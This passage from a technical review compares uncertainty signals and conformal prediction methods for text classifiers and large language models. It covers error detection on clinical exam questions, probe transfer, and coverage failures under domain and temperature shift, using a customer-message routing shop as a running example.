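| 4 encyclopedia classes | 10 other classes | Meaning | 75 | 89 | No valid label |
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | Background | 99 | 58 | +0.6 |
| Long film reviews | Short film reviews | Background | 97 | 83 | −6.3 |
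| SNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | Background | 95 | 79 | −22.6 |
| RTE sentence pairs | SNLI sentence pairs | Background | 81 | 45 | +6.9 |
| MNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | Background | 68 | 77 | −8.3 |

The MSP was better on both changes of meaning, and GPT-2 was better on 11 of the 12 changes of background. The MSP's low AUROCs are often harmless, because the classifier still worked on the new text. The MSP's AUROC was between 76 and 86 in the five background pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and between 45 and 67 in the other seven, where accuracy fell less or rose. GPT-2's AUROCs did not split this way. Its second highest was for business reviews, which the classifier handled slightly better than its own film reviews. For the shop, a density score would probably flag most messages from India, including the many that the classifier routes correctly.

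Both signals performed poorly on some text built to expose weaknesses. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but often differ in meaning, GPT-2 reached an AUROC of 98 but the MSP reached only 55. The classifier had learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence follows from the other. On pairs from the Stress Test, a collection of altered sentence pairs, that had the phrase "and true is true" added five times, Arora and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 20 for GPT-2. This is far below chance, because language models give repeated text a high probability, which can make it look familiar.

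In Ulmer and colleagues' tests on Danish, the models that were better at recognizing unfamiliar text were worse at signaling their errors on it. The BERT models separated tweets from news with an AUROC of 0.86, while the LSTMs scored between 0.50 and 0.65. But BERT's uncertainty tracked its loss on the tweets much less closely than the LSTMs' did. On Finnish, no model exceeded an AUROC of 0.67 at telling unfamiliar text from familiar text.

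In more recent work, distance scores still do best at recognising unfamiliar text. *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026) uses news articles as familiar text and four other datasets as unfamiliar text. The two methods with the highest AUROC, HUQ and NUQ, compare a text's internal vector with those of the training data. The paper's own method, which changes the classifier's final layer, came close to them and beat the MSP on all four datasets. The AUROC here measures how well a score detects text from another dataset, not how well it detects wrong predictions, so these results do not conflict with the unstable distance scores that Khallaf and Sharoff found.

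Distance scores also need enough training examples. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of a covariance matrix, and the usual estimate of that matrix has no inverse if there are fewer examples than dimensions. The smaller RoBERTa model produces 768-dimensional vectors, so a new category with 20 examples per label causes problems. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) replaces the usual estimate with ones designed for small samples, such as shrinkage, which pulls the matrix towards a simpler one. Researchers have studied this area less for text than for images, and *AP-OOD* (2026) describes detection methods designed for natural language as underexplored.

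Using such a detector to decide which questions to answer can reduce the number a system answers at a given accuracy. Kamath and colleagues trained one with the same features and data as their calibrator, but to recognise unfamiliar questions instead of errors. At 80% accuracy, the system answered 37.9% of questions with this detector, compared with 48.2% with plain MSP, because the detector rejected many unfamiliar questions that the model could answer.

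Zheng and colleagues instead recommend using shift detection to check first whether a whole source of text is too unfamiliar. The system would send such sources directly to people and apply confidence thresholds only to the rest. They did not build or test this system. It would have given up few correct results on their tweets, where nearly every sentence had an error, but on the business reviews it could have sent people a source that the classifier handled with 94% accuracy.

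## What tests show for large language models

The widest comparison across subjects comes from medicine. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave ten open models 1,810 exam questions of six types, such as diagnosis and treatment, from eleven clinical specialties. For each question, the models wrote a full answer and named one of four options. The study compared four signals: the average probability of the answer's tokens, the probability of the whole answer, a confidence rating the model gave after a second prompt, and semantic entropy over ten sampled answers. For semantic entropy, it grouped the samples by the option they named, which avoids the mistakes that occur when grouping free text.

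Semantic entropy had the best combination of ranking and calibration. The table shows its results at a sampling temperature of 1, but the main runs used 0.6 and gave broadly similar results.

| Model | Kind | Accuracy | AUROC for errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | General | 42% | 0.868 | 0.101 |
| Mistral, 7B | General | 47% | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | General | 58% | 0.806 | 0.048 |
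| Mixtral, 8x7B | General | 60% | 0.708 | 0.040 |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3, 8B | Medical | 67% | 0.781 | 0.030 |
| OpenBioLLM, 70B | Medical | 70% | 0.856 | 0.093 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | Reasoning | 77% | 0.898 | 0.119 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | General | 77% | 0.858 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | General | 78% | 0.873 | 0.040 |
| s1.1, 32B | Reasoning | 84% | 0.852 | 0.081 |

A model's confidence scores could rank its answers well and still be poorly calibrated. The smallest model, Llama 3.2, answered the fewest questions correctly, but in the main runs it had the highest AUROC and some of the worst calibration. Its AUROC was probably high because a weak model often guesses. When it answers the same question again, its guesses vary among the four options, so their high entropy makes them easy to detect.

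Signal quality also varied with the type of question. In paediatrics, DeepSeek-R1 was right more often than the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 (89% against 85%) but had worse calibration. On questions about procedures and operations, which were among the hardest, OpenBioLLM had the highest accuracy but the worst AUROC and calibration. A hospital that chose it for its accuracy on these questions would get poor warnings about its mistakes.

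Text from a rare specialty can still be familiar to a model. Four of the five less common specialties were no harder than the six common ones. DeepSeek-R1, for example, answered 86% to 93% of their questions correctly, compared with 83% to 89% in the common specialties. The questions came from free online practice exams, which the models may have seen in training. In the fifth, speech-language pathology, all ten models scored between 27% and 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Because such different models scored so similarly, the answer key may contain mistakes, which no uncertainty signal can predict.

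Sampling ten answers takes a lot of compute, so Testoni and Calixto also tried to estimate uncertainty from a single reasoning trace, the working that a reasoning model writes out with its answer. They fitted a regression to the length of the trace, the number of questions the model wrote to itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait". On the common specialties, this gave DeepSeek-R1 an AUROC of 0.793, against 0.837 for semantic entropy and 0.686 for the probability of the whole answer. For s1.1 it gave 0.769, no better than the probability of the whole answer (0.773) and well below semantic entropy (0.861). The regression had lower ECE than semantic entropy on both models, but it was fitted with the correct answers to 40% of the questions. A regression fitted to one model also can't simply be applied to another, because more uses of "Wait" lowered the predicted chance of a correct answer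 for DeepSeek-R1 and raised it for s1.1.

### The smallest conformal sets missed the target

The clinical study also built conformal sets for three of the models on the six common specialties, with a target of 90% coverage. It sampled 20 answers to each question and set each option's nonconformity score to one minus its share of those answers. It set the threshold with 320 calibration questions per specialty.

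| Model | Most frequent answer correct | Coverage | Average set size | Samples an option needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 82.7% | 85.5% | 1.08 | 7 of 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 89.7% | 93.8% | 1.18 | 5 of 20 |
| OpenBioLLM, 70B | 79.9% | 90.1% | 1.40 | 4 of 20 |

Llama 3.1 had the smallest sets and was the only model to miss the 90% coverage target. Anyone who took small sets as a sign of confidence would have trusted it over DeepSeek-R1, which was more accurate and had higher coverage. The threshold set on the calibration questions was too strict for the test questions. The correct option appeared at least once among Llama's 20 samples for 95.4% of questions, so a looser threshold could have reached the target.

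With 870 test questions, chance alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall of 4.5 points. Testoni and Calixto attribute it to poor generalisation from the calibration data to the test data. If so, exchangeability failed even though both sets of questions came from the same collection, with no deliberate shift between them. Llama's coverage was below 90% in all six specialties.

OpenBioLLM was the least accurate of the three and reached the target by returning more options, as the method is designed to do. Its coverage in infectious diseases was 86.2%, below the target, but with about 145 questions per specialty, a gap of that size could be due to chance.

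### Familiar questions and invented ones

Wang and colleagues compared familiar with unfamiliar text, which the clinical study did not do. They tested twelve methods on one model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, using stories with questions (CoQA) and simple reading puzzles (bAbI) as familiar text and ALCUNA questions about artificial entities as unfamiliar text. They concluded that density methods, such as the Mahalanobis distance, and P(True) do best on unfamiliar questions, but this conclusion depends on who marks the answers. The table gives the PRR of five methods when students mark the answers and, for the ALCUNA questions, also when another language model, Gemma, marks them.

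| Method | CoQA, students | bAbI, students | ALCUNA, students | ALCUNA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.17 | 0.42 | 0.71 | −0.13 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Sequence probability | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.51 | −0.37 |
| Mahalanobis distance | −0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| P(True) | −0.03 | −0.38 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The Mahalanobis distance was the best of the twelve methods on the invented questions when judged by Gemma's marks, but it tied with P(True) near the bottom when judged by the students' marks, where mean token entropy came first. P(True) was not a good signal by either set of marks. Wang and colleagues relied on Gemma because its marks were close to the students' on samples of each dataset, but this similarity evidently did not guarantee the same ranking of methods.

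Semantic entropy was among the top four methods on all three datasets when students did the marking, which agrees with the clinical study. The high values on the invented questions may have little to do with detecting wrong answers, though. The answer "I don't know" received full marks there, and the tokens in a stock phrase like that are easy to predict, which could by itself explain why low token entropy went with high marks.

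### Other tasks and languages

The LM-Polygraph benchmark gives a second reason to doubt the density methods. Vashurin and colleagues tested Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on question answering, translation and summarisation. They fitted the density methods on 1,000 training examples from each dataset. Although this is close to the best case for density methods, most still performed poorly at question answering. A hybrid that combined density with token probabilities did well. P(True) was mostly no better than rejecting outputs at random, perhaps because the models were too small to judge their own answers.

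They also tested methods that need only a model's text output, using GPT-4o-mini and instruction-tuned versions of the two open models. Agreement between sampled answers worked better than stated confidence on CoQA and trivia questions, but stated confidence worked better on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. In the clinical study, by contrast, sampling did best on multiple-choice questions. This may be because the clinical models wrote longer answers and saw the options in a new order each time, which could reveal guesses that one-letter answers to a fixed list would hide.

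Vashurin and colleagues tested uncertainty signals on individual claims in short biographies that models wrote in four languages. The best signal was claim-conditioned probability (CCP), which is based on whether the likely alternatives to each token would change the claim's meaning. The table compares its AUROC for unsupported claims with that of the plain probability of the claim's tokens.

| Language and model | CCP | Token probability |
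|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.61 | 0.51 |

Nearly every row uses a different model, so the apparent decline from English to Chinese may not be due to language. Only Jais appears in two languages, and its two signals moved in opposite directions between them. All four languages also have a great deal of text online. In a low-resource language, one with little text to train on, the model that judges whether two claims mean the same thing could fail as well as the model that writes them. A shop whose customers write in such a language would need to test for this on its own labelled messages.

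### Calibration over long reasoning

In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) collected 685,000 answers to science and mathematics questions that need several steps of reasoning. The answers came from up to 20 open-weight models, including Llama 3.3, gpt-oss, Magistral, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. They compared four confidence measures on seven datasets. Agreement between the final answers of ten samples was well calibrated, but stated confidence, P(True) and CCP were not.

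CCP ranked claims well in one study and failed at calibration in another. The two results don't conflict, because the second study did not measure how well methods rank errors. Answer length also matters, because CCP multiplies a confidence for every token. Answers to GPQA, a set of expert science questions, averaged 2,403 tokens. At that length, even a confidence of 0.999 per token gives a product of only 0.09, whether or not the final answer is right. Agreement is measured only on the final answers, so the wording of the steps doesn't affect it.

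The result for agreement is also limited because, on multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured calibration on the models' separate judgements of whether each of the four options was correct. Since three of the four options are wrong, a model can make many correct judgements without being able to pick the right answer.

In a separate experiment, the models gave only a letter, and the confidence was the probability of that letter. In many instruction-tuned models, nearly all the probability falls on one option. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning, and their probability was concentrated in the same way. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options in their traces, and their calibration was about as good as that of the models they were built from, or better. The models differed by the company that trained them, not by size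 or design. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain this but could not check. A model's size therefore doesn't predict whether its token probabilities will be usable, but plotting them before setting a threshold would help show this.

### Whether trained probes transfer

A probe learns from labelled answers which patterns inside a model accompany mistakes. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how well this learning transfers to other data. They used seven datasets in three formats: short factual answers, yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. They trained linear probes on 19 kinds of internal feature from five models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. The table gives AUROC in per cent for some of the features.

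| Feature the probe reads | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal state, averaged over tokens and layers | 82.8 | 79.7 | 64.0 |
| Internal state at the last token | 81.9 | 79.2 | 60.3 |
| Lookback ratio | 82.4 | 82.1 | 54.7 |
| Internal variance | 75.6 | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Distance from correct training answers | 64.8 | 56.1 | 45.8 |

The first column averages all five models and the other two are for Qwen3 8B alone, so small differences between them mean little, but the drops in the last column are large enough to matter. The lookback ratio measures how much attention the model pays to the question compared with the text it has already written. It was one of the best features on familiar data and did no worse on a new dataset in the same format, but in a new format it was little better than chance. Internal variance, which combines the spread of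 the model's internal states across layers with token entropy, scored lower on familiar data but hardly changed on the new datasets.

The lookback ratio gives the probe one number per attention head, while internal variance gives it three numbers in total. A probe with many inputs can more easily learn patterns specific to one format, such as how a model attends to a list of options. Consistent with this, replacing the linear probe with a larger network generally made transfer worse. With single-number features, probes trained on different datasets sometimes learned opposite directions for the same feature and so ranked the same answers in nearly reverse order. The ranking of the features also changed considerably on Gemma 3, so internal variance is not a safe choice for every model.

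Bu, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a much more favourable result in *DUD*. Their method adds noise to the model's input, which lowers the probability of its answer. It then restores one part of one layer at a time to its original state and records how the probability changes. A small network, called a probe, learns to predict errors from these changes. They tested the method on Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. After training on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.868 on SQuAD, where a rival probe reached 0.613. Its performance generally fell by less than 5% on new datasets, while that of the rivals fell by 15% to 20%.

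The results of these studies conflict less than they seem to, for two reasons. First, Bu and colleagues used four question-answering datasets, so their test resembles the middle column of the table, where the lookback ratio also held up. Second, they labelled answers with ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that can inflate a signal's score if the signal tracks answer length. They also checked their results with exact match and BERTScore, but these too compare an answer's words or word vectors with a reference. If length affects the labels in the same way on every dataset, a probe that has partly learned length will appear to transfer. Srey and colleagues instead had a language model mark the short factual answers, and its marks matched human ones on 94% to 98% of a sample.

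Moving from short answers to longer text is a harder test. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on 256 labelled claims from biographies written by Qwen3 8B. The probe's AUROC was 78.2% on other claims from the same set, 64.7% on a second set of biographies and 56.3% on texts about books. Some of this drop may come from the labels, because the model that checked the claims had reference texts for the first set but not for the others.

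They also trained probes on about 7,000 short benchmark answers and applied them to the long texts without further labels. The results below are averages over eight subjects for the best of these probes and for token entropy, which needs no training.

| Model | Best pretrained probe | Token entropy | Semantic entropy, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 68.7 | 68.2 | 66.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | 60.6 | 62.6 |
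| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.4 | 66.2 | 63.4 |

The gains over token entropy are below one percentage point, about the size of the standard errors, and the first column shows the best of several probes, chosen after the fact. Srey and colleagues recommend such probes as a starting point until labels from the new setting are available. Based on these figures, a shop with no labelled Indian messages has little reason to prefer a probe to plain entropy. The case for a probe is better once the shop has a few hundred labels, because most features needed only 128 to 256 examples to come close to their best performance on familiar data.

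### When several answers are right

Nearly all of these tests assume that each question has one right answer. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, which they revised in January 2026, explain why entropy works under that assumption and what happens without it. They compare the model's distribution over possible meanings, $p$, with the true distribution of answers, $p^*$, and measure the model's error as

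$$\text{EU} = \text{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p) = \sum_y p^*(y)\,\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}.$$

The error is zero when the two distributions match. If only one answer $y^*$ is right, the formula reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees a large error, because a model that spreads its probability widely can't put much on the right answer. If it divides its probability equally among four answers, the right one gets at most 0.25, so the error is at least 2 bits.

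Low entropy offers a weaker guarantee, because the model has put almost all its probability on one answer, which may be wrong. But each confident mistake adds a lot to the model's average loss, so a model with a low average loss can't make many of them. This part of the argument is most at risk on unfamiliar text. If the average loss rises there, low entropy no longer rules out frequent confident errors.

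When a question has several right answers, both guarantees disappear. One question in the study's data asks for the name of a princess in the film *Frozen*. The researchers estimated the true distribution as 67% Elsa and 33% Anna, based on how often texts mention each name. A model with exactly those probabilities has an entropy of 0.92 bits and no error. A model that gives Elsa 99% and Anna 1% has a lower entropy, 0.08 bits, but an error of 1.29 bits, so entropy ranks the two models in the wrong order.

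No other calculation on the model's probabilities can solve this, because every distribution $p$ is exactly right for one possible true distribution $p^*$ and far off for another. Ensembles have the same problem. If one model always answers Elsa and another always answers Anna, their complete disagreement is normally taken as a sign of ignorance, yet their average would be exactly right if both names were equally common.

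On two datasets of such questions, Tomov and colleagues found that methods based on output probabilities, internal states and ensembles all performed close to chance. The methods were tested on estimating the distance between two distributions, which is a different task from flagging wrong answers. The model that says Elsa 99% of the time has a large error by their measure, but a user who wanted the name of one princess would be satisfied every time. That error matters more when the proportions are important, such as with messages that experienced employees would split evenly between billing and delivery. The true distributions are also open to question, since the number of texts that mention Elsa does not determine how often a model should name her.

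### How far the results reach current models

Most models in these studies are open and have 3 to 70 billion parameters. The newest closed model is GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and has since replaced several times. Testoni and Calixto tested semantic entropy on it and on the smaller GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4.1 answered 88% to 94% of questions correctly in every specialty except speech-language pathology. Semantic entropy detected its errors with an AUROC of about 0.75 in four of the six common specialties, 0.84 in paediatrics and 0.90 in cardiology. In several specialties, the GPT models' errors were harder to detect than those of much smaller open models.

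These figures are imprecise because high accuracy leaves few errors to test. GPT-4.1's best AUROC, 0.95 in clinical psychology, is based on six or seven errors in 106 questions. In gastroenterology it made about 14 errors, which gives its AUROC of 0.75 a standard error of roughly 0.08. Much of the variation between specialties could therefore be due to chance.

The study also reports strong calibration for the GPT models, but at least one of the figures can't be right. In speech-language pathology, GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 31% and an AUROC of 0.50. At that accuracy, a confidence score that can't separate right answers from wrong ones has a Brier score of at least 0.21, so the average of Brier score and ECE must be at least 0.10, but the study reports 0.016. Until someone recomputes these values, they are poor evidence that GPT-4.1 is well calibrated.

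Developers sometimes publish their own calibration results. According to Müller and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) recorded that ECE got worse after instruction tuning but did not analyse how the scores had shifted. A single ECE from a developer's report or system card is of limited use to a buyer because it describes one signal, often the probability of an answer letter, on one set of questions.

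The mathematical results apply to models of any size, so even a future model's output probabilities cannot be used to determine how many right answers a question has. The measured values carry over to new models much less well, because the mix of errors changes as models improve. In the experiments by Tan and colleagues, only the inconsistent errors became rarer in larger models. If that pattern continues, checking agreement between samples will catch a smaller share of the remaining errors, even as the total number of errors falls. GPT-4.1's modest AUROC fits this pattern but is too imprecise to confirm it.

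Limited access to a model also restricts which signals a developer can use. The GPT results cover only semantic entropy, and Testoni and Calixto note that they had neither token probabilities nor reasoning traces for these models. That rules out most of the signals that take less compute, including any probe on the model's own states. A developer can instead pass the finished answer through an open model and probe that model's states. Srey and colleagues did this with text from Qwen3 8B. When they passed it through Qwen3 4B, the best pretrained probe had an AUROC of 69.4%, about the same as with Qwen3 8B's own states. With Gemma 3 12B, the best AUROC was 64.3%. These were all small open models, so a shop that rents a much stronger one would have to test the method on its own messages.

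## Why conformal coverage fails on changed text, and what restores it

The shop's conformal threshold comes from British messages. Its coverage on new text depends on how often the true labels there score at or below that old threshold, $\hat q$:

$$\text{coverage on new text} = P_{\text{new}}\bigl(s(X,Y) \le \hat q\bigr).$$

Suppose the threshold is 0.80, so a label needs a probability of at least 0.20 to enter the set. In Britain, 10% of true labels score above 0.80, so coverage is 90%. If 35% of true labels in India score above 0.80, coverage there is 65%, whatever the size of the sets. Once exchangeability fails, coverage can fall as far as zero, as it would if every calibration score were 0 and every true label on the new text scored 1.

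The shop can measure set sizes without knowing the right answers, but it needs those answers to measure coverage. Suppose the classifier gives 600 of 1,000 Indian messages the probabilities (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the other 400 (0.48, 0.30, 0.15, 0.07). Each message in the first group gets one label and each in the second gets two, so the average set size is 1.4. If the probabilities are accurate, coverage is 89%. If the classifier misreads Indian payment terms, the one-label sets might contain the right team only 60% of the time and the two-label sets 72.5% of the time, so the same sets would have 65% coverage. Adding up the probabilities inside each set wouldn't reveal the drop, because the totals average 89% in both cases.

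Unfamiliar text doesn't always lower coverage, because coverage depends only on the scores of the true labels. The film-review classifier that was just as accurate on Yelp's business reviews might keep its coverage there.

### Thresholds borrowed from another subject

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering*, tested the exchangeability assumption by calibrating on one exam subject and measuring coverage on another. When both sets of questions came from the same subject, coverage stayed close to its 90% target. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, cite that study as evidence that coverage often falls short when the subjects differ. They ran a larger test of the same kind on 16 open models, using LAC scores and permitting 10% error. Their questions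 had six answer options and came from 17 subjects of the MMLU exam benchmark, and they tried all 272 ordered pairs of different subjects. Every model had pairs on which coverage fell well below 90%, and for several models coverage was below 90% on more than half of the pairs.

The actual error rate can far exceed the permitted one. In *SConU*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calibrated Llama 3.1 8B on psychology questions with a permitted error of 28%, then applied the threshold to 13 other subjects. Most exceeded the limit, and in mathematics the sets missed the right answer 83% of the time. The model does well in psychology, so the true answers there get low nonconformity scores and the threshold is strict. In mathematics, the right option often doesn't meet that threshold, and sometimes no option does. With thresholds from psychology or biology, sets in other subjects contained less than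 one option on average, which means many were empty.

### The same questions under different settings

Coverage can also fail when the text stays the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only how a trained model runs, by varying the temperature and the level of quantisation (storing the model's weights with fewer bits to save memory). They tested eight models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using 12 settings that combined four temperatures from 0.5 to 2 with three number formats.

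For their main comparison, they aimed for 90% coverage, ran every model at temperature 0.5 in a 4-bit format, and took the threshold from each of the 12 settings in turn. The table averages the eight models' results on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions with up to ten options.

| Source of the threshold | Coverage | Options in the average set |
|---|---|---|
| The same setting | 90% | 7.1 |
| Another setting, average of 11 | 64% | 4.0 |
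| Another setting, worst of 11 | 51% | 2.6 |
| All 12 settings pooled | 69% | 4.4 |
| Largest of the 12 thresholds | 92% | 7.5 |

Coverage was 0.902 when the settings matched but averaged 0.639 when they differed, even though the questions and trained models were the same. The sets also shrank by more than 40%, which would look like an improvement to anyone tracking only set size.

Low temperatures cause this by sharpening the probabilities. For one-token labels, halving the temperature squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the shop calibrates at a temperature of 1 and gets the usual probability cut-off of 0.20. A message with probabilities (0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05) for billing, delivery, returns and account access gets the set {billing, delivery}. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become about (0.83, 0.14, 0.02, 0.01) and only billing remains, so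 the set misses the right team if that team is delivery. A cut-off calibrated at 0.5 would have been lower, because the probabilities of the true labels in the calibration set would have shifted in the same way.

Sharpening can also raise coverage. If the classifier's top label is right more than 90% of the time, the threshold usually falls among true labels that the classifier already ranks first, and sharpening lowers their scores. This may be why the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had more coverage than it needed on DBpedia-14, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 classes. Its coverage rose from 91% to 95% with thresholds from other settings. Its matched sets averaged 0.92 labels, so some were empty and its accuracy must have been above 90%. Doula and Mühlhäuser have no theory that predicts whether coverage will rise or fall.

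The figure of 0.639 comes from a harsh case, the lowest temperature tested (0.5). When Doula and Mühlhäuser kept the 4-bit format but averaged over all four operating temperatures, mismatched coverage on MMLU-Pro was 0.842. Coverage also fell less on easier tasks, even at a temperature of 0.5. It averaged 0.827 on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, and stayed within a few points of the target on a set of phone commands. Temperature probably caused most of the loss in coverage, because averaging over all three number formats at an operating temperature of 0.5 gave 0.648, close to 0.639. But these averages always include thresholds from other temperatures, so they can't isolate the effect of quantisation.

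This failure is easy to repair. After changing a setting, the shop can run its old labelled messages through the model again and compute a new threshold. If it can't tell which setting will be in use, it can compute a threshold for each one and apply the largest, which guarantees the target coverage in every listed setting. In the audit, this raised the size of the sets from 7.1 to 7.5 options per question. Pooling the scores from all settings guarantees the target only on average over a stable mixture of settings. Neither repair helps when the messages themselves change.

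### Giving more weight to relevant old messages

If the shop has no labels for its Indian messages, it can try to make its British calibration set resemble them. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in 2019, weights each British message by how much more common such messages are in Indian traffic. If messages about mobile payments make up 2% of British traffic and 10% of Indian traffic, each British one counts five times. With exact weights, this restores the coverage guarantee when only the mix of messages changes (covariate shift). It would not help if the shop changed which labels are correct, for example by moving refunds from billing to returns.

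The ratio between the two frequencies is hard to estimate for whole sentences because they almost never repeat. In 2023, Barber and colleagues published a more general version, non-exchangeable conformal prediction, in which the user picks fixed weights by judgement. It doesn't assume covariate shift, but its coverage can fall below the target by an amount nobody can measure without labels from the new text. According to Lin and colleagues, earlier researchers working on language models chose these weights by rules of thumb, such as similarity to the new prompt.

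Their own method, domain-shift-aware conformal prediction, estimates the weights from data:

1. Turn the labelled old prompts and a batch of unlabelled new prompts into vectors with a sentence-embedding model.
2. Train a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. If it gives an old prompt a probability $\hat p$ of being new, the prompt's weight is $w = \frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p} \times \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}$.
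3. Compute the nonconformity score of the true label for each old prompt.
4. Add up all the weights, plus an extra mass $\lambda$ equal to the largest weight. The extra mass stands for the unknown score of the new prompt and counts as infinitely high.
5. Take as the threshold the smallest score at which the weights of all scores up to that point reach a share $1-\alpha$ of the total. If no score does, return every label.

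With 1,000 British and 1,000 Indian messages, a British message that the domain classifier considers 80% likely to be Indian gets a weight of 4, and one at 20% gets 0.25. The last two steps are easiest to follow with nine calibration scores, 0.1 to 0.9, and a permitted error of 20%:

| Weights of the nine scores | Extra mass | Total | Weight needed (80%) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 each | 1 | 10 | 8 | 0.8 |
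| 1 for the first six, 2 for the last three | 2 | 14 | 11.2 | 0.9 |
| 1 for the first eight, 10 for the last | 10 | 28 | 22.4 | None, so every label |

In the first row, the weights reach 8 at the eighth score, as in the ordinary procedure. In the second row, they add up to only 10 at a score of 0.8, so the threshold moves up to 0.9. In the third row, all nine weights add up to 18, short of the 22.4 required. One old message dominates that calibration set, and a single example isn't enough evidence to exclude any label. At a permitted error of 10%, no label can be excluded whenever the largest weight exceeds one ninth of the sum of the weights. The shop can check this before labeling any Indian messages.

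This method differs from weighted conformal prediction, which uses the new message's own weight as the extra mass. Suppose all nine old scores have a weight of 1 and a very unusual new message has a weight of 10. The total is then 19 and the weight needed is 15.2, but the old scores add up to only 9, so weighted conformal prediction returns every label. This method keeps the threshold at 0.8. That avoids many useless sets, but it also removes the added caution for unusual messages.

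A related weakness appears when the two kinds of text hardly overlap. Suppose the domain classifier recognises British messages so reliably that each gets a weight of about 0.01. The extra mass is then also about 0.01, so every share is the same as with weights of 1, and the threshold does not move. Lin and colleagues say their method becomes more cautious when all the weights are low, but with their default $\lambda$ only uneven weights have that effect. The shop should therefore check how well the domain classifier separates the two countries' messages. If it is almost never wrong, the British messages contain too little information about the Indian ones for reweighting to help.

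The guarantee reflects this limit. Lin and colleagues prove that

$$\text{coverage} \ge 1 - \alpha - \sum_i E[\pi_i d_i],$$

where $\pi_i$ is the share of the total weight on old example $i$, and $d_i$ measures how much the joint distribution of the scores changes when that example's score swaps places with the new one. The loss is small if heavily weighted old messages have true-label scores like those of the new messages, even when the wording is very different. Measuring $d_i$ would require right answers for the new text, so the shop can't turn the formula into a number.

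In the test on 272 subject pairs, the method raised median coverage for all 16 models and left far fewer pairs well below 90%. It helped most where the standard sets had fallen furthest short, and the sets grew only modestly. Lin and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that the method corrects for the shift rather than simply enlarging every set. But loosening the threshold for every pair would also tend to help most where coverage was lowest, because those pairs have the most room to improve. A stricter comparison would loosen the standard threshold until its sets were as large on average as the method's.

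The method needs little compute once the models' answer scores exist, and its calculations ran on a laptop. Results were similar with three embedding models and three kinds of domain classifier. The method needs a batch of new prompts in advance, whereas *CoFact*, a method for checking the facts in free text, updates its estimate of the ratio as prompts arrive, which suits a service whose traffic keeps changing.

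### Declining to answer unusual messages

Wang and colleagues leave the threshold alone and refuse messages that look unlike the calibration set. Their method, selective conformal uncertainty, measures the entropy $H$ of the model's output and computes

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : H_i \ge H_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose the shop has 99 calibration messages and three of them have at least as much entropy as the new one. Then $p$ is 4/100, or 0.04, and at a 5% significance level the system declines to answer. A stricter version counts only calibration messages whose own conformal set, built from the others, contained the right label.

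The test needs no labels from the new text and no batch of new prompts. When the psychology threshold was applied to mathematics, the test cut the error from 83% to 15%, below the 28% limit. Some other pairs of subjects still exceeded their limit, but the stricter version brought them within it. The limit was so high because the method builds its sets from sampled answers. In at least one subject, the samples lacked the right option for about 27% of the questions, and no threshold can include an answer that the model never produced.

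These error rates cover only the questions the system answered. With the stricter version and a threshold from psychology or biology, every set for an answered question in the other subjects contained exactly one option, and in most of those subjects that option was always correct. A system that answered only questions that were easy for its model would get the same result, so we can't judge this result without knowing what share of questions the system declined.

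Both versions amount to an entropy cut-off, because $p$ depends on the new message only through its entropy. A confidently misrouted message therefore passes, such as "UPI debited, order not showing" with a probability of 0.97 for account access. The filter also breaks exchangeability, the assumption it is meant to protect, because it removes high-entropy messages from the new text but not from the calibration set. This happens even if there was no shift before filtering. Low-entropy messages are usually easier, which tends to raise coverage, but conformal prediction does not guarantee this.

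### Using some labels from the new text

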